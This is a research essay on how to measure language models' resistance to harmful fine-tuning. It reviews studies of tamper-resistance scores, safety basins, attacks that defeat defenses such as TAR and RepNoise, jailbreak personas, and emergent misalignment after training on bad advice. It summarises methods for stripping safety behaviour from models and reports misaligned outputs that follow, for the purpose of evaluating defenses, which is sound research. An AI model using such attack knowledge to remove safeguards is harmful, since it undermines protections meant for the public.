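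A model may not cross the threshold because it keeps refusing, levels off just below it, or loses its general abilities before it becomes harmful enough. All three count as "more than 1,000" if no configuration met both conditions within the budget. But the reason matters, because if a model lost its abilities, the attack may have been badly tuned, and a gentler version might succeed.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that doesn't need a threshold. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. Their tamper resistance integral multiplies safety by capability at each step t and adds up the results over an attack of T steps:

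TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. The scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.358, so they appear to be per-step averages rather than totals. This method gives every model a score, including those that never fail.

But the product mixes the durability of a model's safety with its general capability. A weak model with a capability of 0.4 whose safety stays at 0.9 throughout the attack would score 0.36. A stronger model with a capability of 0.7 whose safety falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 would score 0.35. The scores are almost equal, although the attack removed nearly all of the second model's safety and none of the first's.

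Small differences in the published scores are also hard to interpret. Halving the batch size changed the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, which is more than the gap between this model (0.316) and either of two defended versions of Llama 3 8B (0.321 and 0.297). The study measured safety by how often models got questions about hazardous biology wrong, so the ranking may not hold for refusals. The integral is useful as a second outcome, but attack cost is easier to interpret.

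Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that safety sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. Some of these recoveries may be noise, since each test had only 100 questions. A real recovery wouldn't help the defender much, because an attacker can save the model at its most harmful point. So the first crossing is what matters, once the tester confirms it by testing the same saved model on new requests.

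### Tune the attack to each model

When every model is attacked with the same settings, the results partly depend on how well those settings suit each model. This may help explain why Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no emergent misalignment. Searching for good settings for each model separately, as Hossain and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

The search for attack configurations has to be equally thorough for every model, because trying more of them tends to find one that needs less fine-tuning. It should also select the configuration that crosses the threshold soonest. Hossain and colleagues selected the one with the highest final harmfulness, which can be a different configuration because a slow attack can end up more harmful than a fast one.

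Part of the winning configuration's advantage will be luck. If 40 configurations are equally good and their measured results differ only by normally distributed noise, the best one will look about 2.2 standard deviations better than it really is. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the winning configuration with new random seeds and testing it on requests that the search didn't use.

Even a careful search can miss an easier attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, and found that modest changes to the training schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. A different implementation of the same training procedure also made attacks more reliable. The effort measured in such a search is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need.

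### Require the model to stay capable

Without a limit on capability loss, the easiest way to stop a model from refusing may be to badly damage its capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the full fine-tuning run that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, as measured by StrongREJECT, cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be of little use to an attacker.

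A limit based on a model's own starting score can count a model as capable even if its defense has already made it much weaker. The public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. It could lose a tenth of its 0.18 and still count as capable. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a grader that accepted them raised the score only to 0.24. Testers should therefore also set a minimum starting score for models in the comparison.

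A single capability test can miss serious damage. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that a version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 65.7% to 55.0% and its score on grade-school math problems from 74.4% to 4.8%. In TamperBench, MMLU-Pro was a better proxy for damage from attacks. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, math and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Adding a short math test would still be a sensible precaution, since it takes little compute.

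### Repeat the attack

Running an attack only once can understate how harmful it can make a model. The original evaluation of RepNoise presented the training examples in a fixed order, which removed all randomness. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings they tested, the most harmful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack.

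They got a similar result for TAR, which is supposed to stop a model from relearning hazardous biology. In the original evaluation, two attacks failed and a third raised accuracy on a biology test to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The original results may have been due to luck, since they were within the range of the new ones.

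An attacker can repeat an attack that needs little compute and keep the best result, so the relevant measure for security is the least fine-tuning that removed the safety behavior in any of several runs. For a correlation study, the median is better because the minimum depends heavily on one lucky run and on the number of runs. Reporting both takes no extra training.

Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial choices also changed safety scores after harmless fine-tuning. They trained two small models on two datasets with five random seeds each, saved 150 versions during training and tested how often these fulfilled unsafe requests. When they tested the same model five times with random sampling, the scores differed, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model produced one answer that scolded the user for a racist request and another that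 complied with it.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models. Testers who use different temperatures could therefore get different gaps between the same two models. Using temperature 0 for the main comparison removes sampling noise, and a second test at a typical temperature shows whether the ranking holds.

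Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs even when they are expensive, and ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. A correlation study needs both repeated runs and many models.

### Check the judge

Judge errors move the crossing point. If the judge detects a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true success rate p appears as

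s·p + f·(1 − p).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a measured ASR of 50% means the true rate is about 53%. If f is 0.2, the true rate is about 43%. This difference would shift the crossing by less than half a step on the Llama-2 curve, but could shift it by hundreds of steps on a flatter curve. The error rates may also differ between models, for instance if one often gives vague answers that sound compliant.

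The judge that Fraser and colleagues used had 81% agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is related to the Fleiss' kappa used for consistency. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacks with two versions of the StrongREJECT judge. Qwen3-4B's average score over the malicious attacks was 0.76 with one version and 0.62 with the other, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 with only the first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 and 0.76, so changing the judge widened the gap between the two models from 0.09 to 0.14.

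Safety tests also agree only partly with each other. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, increases in StrongREJECT scores had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests. A tester should use the same judge and the same requests for all models, then have people label a sample of each model's answers near its crossing point, where mistakes matter most.

### Measure three costs for each model

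To tell whether a model's safety behavior comes from a stable character or a single mechanism, a tester needs to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove that behavior with three kinds of data: harmful data from many categories, harmful data from one category, and harmless data. When training on one harmful category, the tester should record when the model crosses the threshold in that category and when it crosses it in the others.

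Resistance to harmless fine-tuning data is weak evidence of resistance to harmful data. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 without CRL, a defense that reshapes how a model represents harmful requests, and 0.26 with it. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Tests with harmless data also need more training steps and a lower threshold, because many models will never reach 50%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses 300 training steps for its main comparison and extends some runs to 1,000 to see whether the loss of safety persists. More runs would probably cross a 20% threshold, but the models must start well below that level.

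The amount of fine-tuning on harmless data needed to remove a model's safety behavior may partly depend on how familiar the data are to that model. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in both datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The model ended up much less harmful than when they trained it on the original answers. A model could therefore look robust because a dataset resembles its own writing, so testers should use at least two harmless datasets with different styles.

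Models that customers can fine-tune only through a company's service don't belong in the same ranking. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after training on the same two datasets, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during or after fine-tuning. If so, the measurement would reflect the service as much as the model.

### Budgets differ too much to compare published results

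*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the fine-tuning attacks in 11 papers, including its own, that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from open models. The longest attack in each paper ranged from 8 to 10,000 steps, and the largest dataset from 2 to 80,000 examples. The table gives the figures for *Deep Ignorance* and three of the earlier papers, by Hu and colleagues (2024), Łucki and colleagues (2024) and Tamirisa and colleagues. The last column is the largest batch size multiplied by the largest number of steps, so it is an upper limit for papers that didn't use both in the same attack.

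| Paper | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attack by Łucki and colleagues ran for six times as many steps as the one by Tamirisa and colleagues, but it may have processed less than a twentieth as many examples. These figures also cover all the training the researchers did. Some attacks succeeded long before the end, so the figures don't measure how much training the attacks needed.

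O'Brien and colleagues used the largest training budget because their models were unusually resistant. They had removed text about hazardous biology before pretraining, and the models still knew little about it after 10,000 steps of training on such text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the circuit breakers defense. But the researchers also tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that made it comply with harmful requests. The amount of training needed to restore missing knowledge therefore can't be used to estimate how much is needed to remove refusals.

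Measured resistance also depends on who runs the attack. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' observation that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defenses last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Even a defense that lasts 10,000 steps may not deter a determined attacker, since each of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. To find out whether consistency predicts how much fine-tuning an attack needs, a tester has to attack every model with the same protocol instead of collecting figures from published papers.

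## Compare consistency with predictors already tested

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether consistency predicts robustness to harmful fine-tuning, but researchers have tested several other predictors. Their results provide a baseline for judging consistency and show where a score based on responses to prompts is likely to fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is still no reliable way to certify that an aligned model stays aligned after local fine-tuning, so even a moderately accurate predictor would be useful.

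The simplest candidate predictor is the refusal rate before the attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attack that overfits a model to ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. The attack greatly weakened refusal in two small models, and the survey suggests that models with stronger initial safety alignment may keep more of their refusals. Two models are too few to confirm this, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite pattern for emergent misalignment. Refusal rates also can't distinguish between models that already refuse nearly all harmful requests.

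### Safety after random weight changes

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) discovered the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* by adding random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models. Small changes left refusals intact, but beyond a certain size refusal collapsed abruptly, while scores on knowledge tests changed more gradually.

They turned this observation into a score called VISAGE, the average margin of safety over many random changes:

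VISAGE = average over α of [S_max − S(θ + αd)], for S < S_max.

θ is the model's weights, and d is a random direction, scaled in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. The scalar α is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. S is the changed model's ASR in percent, so S_max is 100. A model that still refused everything after every change would score 100. Peng and colleagues averaged the score over three random directions, which gave nearly the same result as eight. At 20 steps per direction and 80 test requests per step, the score takes about 4,800 answers and no training.

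Llama-2-7B-Chat had a VISAGE score of 85.32 and Vicuna-7B had a score of 73.26. After full fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on 520 requests was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After a hundred examples, it was 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama-2, which had the higher score, was slightly safer both times, and Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that VISAGE can measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance.

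This is very weak evidence. With only two models, a coin toss would pick the safer one half the time. Vicuna started with a higher ASR (2.5%, against 0.2% for Llama-2), so the plain refusal rate would have predicted the same order. The gap of four points after ten examples is only about twice the standard error from testing 520 requests, and that error doesn't include chance variation in training. Both models were also close to the ceiling that Hossain and colleagues found after strong attacks.

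The paper gives the same Vicuna model a different score, 77.37, in a comparison of system prompts. Using that score would shrink Vicuna's gap to Llama-2 from 12 points to 8. The lower of the two scores is close to Vicuna's score without a system prompt (73.56), so the two tests may have used different prompts.

The formula also leaves out the basin's width, which probably affects how much fine-tuning an attack needs. Taken literally, the condition S < S_max excludes every weight change that raises the ASR to 100%. Suppose one model refuses everything until α reaches 0.1 in either direction and another until it reaches 0.4, and both comply with everything beyond that. Both would score 100, although the second model's basin is four times as wide. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work. Width seems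 more relevant than depth for forecasting how much fine-tuning a model can withstand.

Their keyword check for refusals is another complication, because it counted the gibberish Llama-2 wrote at the largest changes as successful attacks. But the basin kept its shape when they used a safety classifier instead, so this probably affects the edges of the measurement more than the main finding.

The study's closest test of consistency is its comparison of system prompts. Peng and colleagues recomputed VISAGE after assigning each model the "absolutely obedient agent" role from the 2023 attack. Mistral-7B v0.1's score fell from 74.11 to 52.65, while Llama-2's rose from 85.32 to 86.56. The role also changed the ranking, since Mistral-7B v0.2 scored higher than Vicuna-7B v1.5 under the default prompts (82.04 against 77.37) but lower when both had the role (75.54 against 81.61). So even a score computed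 from changed weights depends on the persona, and a tester should compute it under several. The size of the drop under a persona might predict how much harmful fine-tuning an attack requires, but Peng and colleagues didn't fine-tune either Mistral model on harmful data.

### Harmful directions are different

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a specific direction. A random change hardly moves them in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take, because two random directions among n weights typically have a cosine similarity of about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. Random directions don't capture a training path, so Peng and colleagues plotted a fine-tuning run along the line from the initial weights to the final ones.

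Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that the basin is narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They defined an alignment direction as the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its base model. They measured how far they could move the weights along this direction, and along a direction obtained from harmful fine-tuning, before the model became unsafe. Llama-2 stayed safe up to a change of 0.1287 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along the harmful one, a ratio of 13. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

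These ratios compare harmful changes with changes along the alignment direction. For random changes, Yang and colleagues plot a much wider safe region but give no corresponding numbers. Still, the result is a serious problem for VISAGE, because two models with equally wide basins in random directions could have basins of very different widths in the harmful direction.

The same paper allows a rough check of whether measuring tolerance in the harmful direction would fix this, since it also reports the results of training these models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

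| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |

Qwen-2 had the highest tolerance in both directions but ended up the most harmful. Three models are too few to conclude that tolerance doesn't predict robustness. The same training may also move some models' weights farther than others', which is a reason to doubt any score that measures the size of the basin but not how far training moves the weights. Finding the harmful direction requires harmful fine-tuning, so measuring tolerance in that direction saves little work compared with running the attack.

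### What remains of the safety training

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained four models for safety from the base version of Llama-2-7B, each on a different amount of preference data, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples. All four then had an ASR of 0% or 1%, so an ordinary safety test could not distinguish them. After the same fine-tuning on harmless math problems, the ASR was 33% for the model with the least safety data and 15% for the one with the most.

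The difference may be larger than that. The text gives 33% for the smaller dataset, but a table of the same experiment gives 53%, and another table gives 47%. The effect has the same direction whichever figure is right.

Perin and colleagues also measured how prominent the safety training remained in the weights. For each weight matrix, let ΔW_align be the change made by safety training and ΔW_ft the later change made by fine-tuning. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW_align into directions ordered by strength. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the k strongest of these directions. The two quantities are

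R_align = ‖P ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖,

R_ft = ‖P(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. R_align is the share of the original change that lies in the strongest safety directions, and R_ft is the same share after fine-tuning. If R_ft / R_align is close to 1, the safety directions are still as prominent as before. The table gives the results for k = 10, with the ratio calculated from the published values.

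| Safety examples | ASR after math training | R_align | R_ft | R_ft / R_align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53% | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 |
| 32,800 | 32% | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 |
| 45,000 | 36% | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 |
| 65,600 | 15% | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 |

The ratio tracks the loss of safety fairly well, with only the middle two models out of order. However, R_ft requires the fine-tuned weights, so the ratio can help explain damage only after it has happened. R_align is available before fine-tuning, but it doesn't help predict the damage here. The most durable model has the lowest R_align, and the values for the other three don't follow a clear pattern.

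The ratio R_ft/R_align can also fall when fine-tuning doesn't change the weights in the safety directions. Suppose the part of ΔW_align in the strongest directions has size 12 and the rest has size 5. The total is √(12² + 5²) = 13, and R_align is 12/13, or 0.92. If fine-tuning then raises the rest to 16 and the safety part stays at 12, the total becomes 20 and R_ft is 0.60, so the ratio drops to 0.65. A model whose safety training moved its weights farther will tend to have a higher ratio after the same fine-tuning. More data probably did move the weights farther, which might account for much of the correlation.

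Strengthening these directions gives better evidence that they matter. Perin and colleagues added 1.25 times the part of ΔW_align in its six strongest directions back to the weights of the model with 65,600 examples. This reduced the ASR after training on 100 harmful examples from 63% to 9%. Before any fine-tuning, it also lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5 and shortened some of its refusals to just "No". For the model with 22,500 examples, the same method raised the ASR of the obedient-agent attack from 69.3% to 81.3%.

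The amount of safety data doesn't reliably predict robustness when the attack changes. Under the obedient-agent attack, the Llama-2 model with the most safety data had an ASR of 84.3%, compared with 69.3% for the one with the least. For Mistral-7B, more safety data was associated with a higher ASR after math training (22% vs. 12%) but a lower one after training on Alpaca (69% vs. 80%). Some of this variation is noise, since three runs of the obedient-agent attack on the same Mistral model gave ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%.

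Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested how the amount of safety data affects robustness to harmful fine-tuning. They built safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and then trained each on 100 harmful examples. Afterwards, the harmfulness score was about 76% for models with 1,000 safety examples and 64% for the model with about 7,700. Part of this difference was there before the attack, when the scores were about 21% and 3%.

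Perin and colleagues' four Llama-2 models would be a useful starting point for testing consistency. They share a base model and a training method and refuse about equally often, but they differ in how much safety they lose. If consistency measures something that refusal rates don't, it should distinguish the model that ended at 15% from the one that ended somewhere between 33% and 53%. The test would only require prompting the models, since the math training is already done, but four models would again be too few for a firm answer.

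### Resistance to prompts and resistance to training

The most informative study for a score built from prompts is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested two groups of models against 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning weights, or fine-tuning it on harmful or harmless data.

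The larger group consisted of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous biology. For each model and attack, Che and colleagues recorded how much the attack raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unlearned material. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few patterns that could account for most of the differences between models. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so the 11 attacks measure fewer than 11 separate weaknesses.

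Across the 65 models, the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. The component that explained the most variation separated the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning (LoRA and full) from everything else. Harmless fine-tuning grouped with the simpler prompt attacks, which don't use the model's gradients.

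An unlearning method can resist prompt attacks well but tampering poorly. With the circuit breakers method, the best prompt attack recovered only 2 percentage points of accuracy, but the best tampering attack recovered 40. The figures for RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, were 8 and 31 points, so RMU was less resistant than circuit breakers to prompts but more resistant to tampering. The ranking doesn't always reverse in this way, because a third method, ELM, did worse than both on both measures, at 14 and 47 points.

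A consistency score is also computed from a model's responses to prompts. If it works like the prompt attacks as a predictor, it should predict how much safety a model loses to harmless fine-tuning better than it predicts how much effort a harmful fine-tuning attack takes. It would still be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on ordinary data, but much less so to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

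A model that withstands harmful fine-tuning will probably withstand prompt attacks too. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60. But the claim about consistency depends on the reverse inference, that a model that withstands prompts will probably withstand harmful fine-tuning.

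This may not apply to refusals, because an attack on unlearning has to restore knowledge, whereas an attack on refusal only has to make a model share knowledge it already has. That difference is smaller than it sounds, since a single training step on 64 non-hazardous biology texts recovered more than 25 points of accuracy for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on such texts could hardly have retaught the knowledge, so most of it must have been hidden. But the attacks on unlearning trained on biology papers, while attacks on refusal train on examples of compliance, and the two kinds of data may affect quite different parts of a model.

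The 65 models also provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Sixty-four are checkpoints from eight training runs, eight per run, and all 65 come from the same original model. For a similar reason, Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

The other group is directly relevant to refusals but contains only nine models. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which isn't surprising because nine models can vary along at most eight. All the attacks had positive weights on the largest component. This looks like a general tendency to be vulnerable, which would support using a score built from prompts, but the ninth model may create such a pattern by itself because it complies from the start and no attack can make it much more compliant.

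Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks in this group. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a strong private attack that works over several turns of conversation. If that result holds up, consistency tests that apply sustained pressure may predict robustness to harmful fine-tuning better than tests that only reword a request.

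Park and colleagues found that assigning a persona shifts a model's activations along an axis related to refusal, and that a prompt's position on this axis strongly predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds. This could connect consistency to robustness. If harmful fine-tuning pushes activations along the same axis, a model that personas barely move might start farther from the point where refusal fails. Fine-tuning might instead bypass the axis, or move every model along it so quickly that the starting position hardly matters. Measuring activations along this axis before and during an attack would help distinguish these possibilities.

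### Predicting damage from the training data

Other researchers have tried to predict the loss of safety from the data used for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, who tracked the two-stage collapse of Qwen3-8B, used the same idea to score individual examples. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences, which gave them a danger direction and a safety direction in the weights. The risk score of an example z is

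score(z) = Σₘ uₘ · (dₘ − sₘ),

where uₘ is the change that one training step on z would make to weight matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix. All three are scaled to a standard length. A high score means that the example moves the model toward the harmful copy more than toward the safe one, even if its text is harmless.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked examples from the Dolly dataset, sorted them into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the ASRs were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the ASR fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases.

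Ranking examples with an existing model that rates the safety of answers separated the riskiest and safest groups fairly well, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared with 49.9 for the new score. This simpler method was much worse at ordering the groups in between, with a steady decline in only one of six cases. A consistency score should also be compared with simple predictors, because a more complicated predictor may add little to them.

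The scores also transferred between models. When Wang and colleagues ranked examples with Qwen3-8B and trained other models on the riskiest group, the ASR reached 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 55.1% for Qwen3-14B and 28.9% for Qwen3-32B. If the training data and settings were the same, the difference of about 50 points between the highest and lowest ASR comes from the models, and a model-side score would need to predict it.

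A model's robustness can also depend on how similar the fine-tuning data is to its earlier training data. Hsiung and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations produced by each safety example and those produced by the later fine-tuning data. They then trained separate models on the most similar and least similar safety examples. With 5,000 safety examples and later fine-tuning on Alpaca, the high-similarity model had a harmfulness score of 44.7%, compared with 39.7% for the low-similarity model. The largest difference they reported was 10.3 points, when they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data as a defense.

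For harmful data without such a defense, the effect nearly vanished or reversed. After training on 100 harmful examples, the high-similarity model scored 67.0% and the low-similarity model 69.7%. With only 1,000 safety examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 76.7% and 76.3%. The similarity measure used by Hsiung and colleagues is therefore a modest predictor for ordinary customization, but not for the attacks that define attack cost here. Wang and colleagues tested only harmless data, so their score hasn't been shown to predict robustness to these attacks either.

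One way to see how these predictors fit together is to split the attack cost K for model m and dataset d into parts:

log K(m, d) = μ + aₘ + b_d + cₘ,d + noise.

The term μ is the overall average, aₘ is the model's general durability, and b_d is how mild or damaging the dataset is. The term cₘ,d covers combinations of model and dataset that do better or worse than their separate effects would predict. Risk scores for training examples mainly estimate b_d, and the similarity between safety data and fine-tuning data is meant to estimate part of cₘ,d, while consistency would have to estimate aₘ.

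This only works if aₘ is large compared with cₘ,d. Suppose model A passes the threshold after 40 examples from one harmful dataset or 80 from another. If model B needs 80 and 160, it is twice as durable with either dataset, and one score per model is enough to show the difference. If B needs 80 and 40, the order depends on the dataset, so no single score can rank the two models correctly for both. The reversal that Perin and colleagues saw between math training and the obedient-agent attack suggests that such cases occur.

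Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on any data, so its developer can't rely on b_d being favorable. This is the strongest reason to want a score for the model itself. Consistency is worth using only if it improves predictions for models and datasets that weren't used to fit the predictor, beyond what refusal rate, model size and depth of refusal already provide. It should also beat VISAGE. Consistency has an advantage over VISAGE for outsiders who can only send prompts, but a developer about to publish a model's weights can use either. Collecting 4,800 answers from copies with randomly changed weights takes about as much compute as collecting a similar number from reworded requests and personas.

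## Test the claim by changing the model's training

A correlation across finished models can't show what makes one more robust than another, because the models differ in too many ways. If one model behaves more consistently and also resists harmful fine-tuning longer, its pretraining data, size or amount of safety training could have caused both. Researchers can remove most of these differences by training a copy of a model to have a more stable character, then applying the same harmful fine-tuning to the copy and the original.

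The copy has then had more training than the original, which could slow later training whatever it taught. A second copy should therefore get the same amount of neutral training. If K₀ is the attack cost of the original, Kₙ that of the neutral copy and Kₛ that of the copy with the stable character, then

log(Kₛ / K₀) = log(Kₛ / Kₙ) + log(Kₙ / K₀).

Suppose the original breaks after 100 harmful examples, the neutral copy after 150 and the stable copy after 160. Neutral training alone raised the number of examples needed by 50%, and the character added only about 7% to that. Without the neutral copy, character training would appear to have caused the whole 60% increase. No published experiment appears to have measured this number for all three models. Existing experiments mostly measure how harmful a model becomes after a fixed attack, and most lack the neutral copy.

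### Eleven characters and the same harmful advice

The experiment in *Context Awareness*, posted in March 2026, is the most direct attempt at this test. It used eleven characters from *Open Character Training* (2025), an open-source method by Maiya and colleagues. The developer first writes a constitution, a list of traits, and pairs each trait with varied situations. For example, a trait about being honest even when the truth is hard to hear comes with questions about job rejection, grief and failed romance. A stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers in character with the constitution in its prompt, as the developers explain on Interconnects. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the smaller model to favor these answers over rejected ones. Finally, the model reflects on its own character and talks with a copy of itself, and further training on this text reinforces the character.

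The characters included goodness, humor, sycophancy, sarcasm and a deliberately misaligned one. Each was a LoRA adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B, and ten of them also existed for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers froze this adapter and trained a second one on top of it, with one pass over harmful advice. They made a separate copy for each of three datasets: bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. (They left a fourth dataset, insecure code, out of the totals because every version stayed above 94% alignment after training on it.)

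Each copy then answered eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times each. This gave 400 answers per dataset and 1,200 per character. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted a score of 30 or less as severe misalignment.

Without character training, 84 of Qwen's 1,200 answers (7.0%) were severely misaligned. The rate was lower for all eleven characters, ranging from 4.4% for humor to 6.0% for the misaligned character. Medical advice did the most damage, with a rate of 13.0% for the baseline and 8.8% for humor. The protection varied by dataset. The mathematical character had a rate of 0.8% after the sports data, compared with 3.5% for the baseline, but its rate after the financial data was 5.2%, higher than the baseline's 4.5%.

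The ranking of the characters on Qwen probably means very little. If eleven versions all had a true rate of 5%, chance alone would typically spread their measured rates over about 2 percentage points, and the observed spread was 1.6. The gap between the characters and the baseline is better supported. The characters' average alignment scores ranged from 84.6 to 85.8, while the baseline averaged 80.0. The researchers trained the baseline only once per dataset, so an unlucky training run could have lowered its score. But that run would have to be much unluckier than any of the other eleven.

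The differences on Llama were much larger. The goodness and loving characters gave no severely misaligned answers in 1,200 each, but 17.2% of the sarcastic character's answers were severely misaligned. Its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training. Birardi, who answered comments on the experiment, said that Llama's worst answers became formulaic and sneering, while Qwen's looked more like a change of values. One commenter proposed a test of whether the sarcastic character is vulnerable because obviously bad advice resembles sarcasm. If so, it should be more vulnerable to obviously bad advice, and the covertly malicious character should be more vulnerable to subtly bad advice. Nobody seems to have run this test.

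### Constitutions written to resist the attack

The researchers also wrote four constitutions to target emergent misalignment directly. Some of the traits in them were instructions to treat a training example, a user's request and the model's own values as different kinds of message. Goodness-Meta-V2, which combined such traits with ordinary good character, had the lowest rate of severe misalignment in the experiment, at 3.8%, but that figure comes from about 240 answers instead of 1,200. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula when rates are low but treat all answers as independent.

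| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers | Severely misaligned | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No character training | 1,200 | 7.0% | 5.7–8.6% |
| Humor | 1,200 | 4.4% | 3.4–5.7% |
| Misaligned character | 1,200 | 6.0% | 4.8–7.5% |
| Goodness-Meta-V2 | about 240 | 3.8% | 2.0–7.0% |
| Goodness-Meta-Full | about 240 | 5.0% | 2.9–8.5% |
| Metacommunication | about 240 | 7.9% | 5.1–12.0% |

The interval for Goodness-Meta-V2 includes the result for humor and just reaches the baseline. The true interval is probably wider, because the answers come from only eight questions. If n answers come in groups of m, and answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

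n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Here each fine-tuned copy answered each question ten times. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only an illustration, 240 answers would be worth about 126, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.6–8.7%. The same problem affects the original characters, which answered each question 50 times. More answers to the same eight questions wouldn't solve it. One of the eight, about making a quick buck, also closely resembles the financial training data, although removing it raised average alignment on that dataset by at most 1.6 points.

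The Metacommunication constitution kept the traits about kinds of message but left out the ones about good character. It did no better than the baseline overall, and after fine-tuning on medical advice its rate was about 16%, compared with 13.0% for the baseline. The 16% comes from 80 answers, so the difference could easily be chance. The overall result is still a reason to doubt that a well-defined character is enough to protect a model, whatever its traits.

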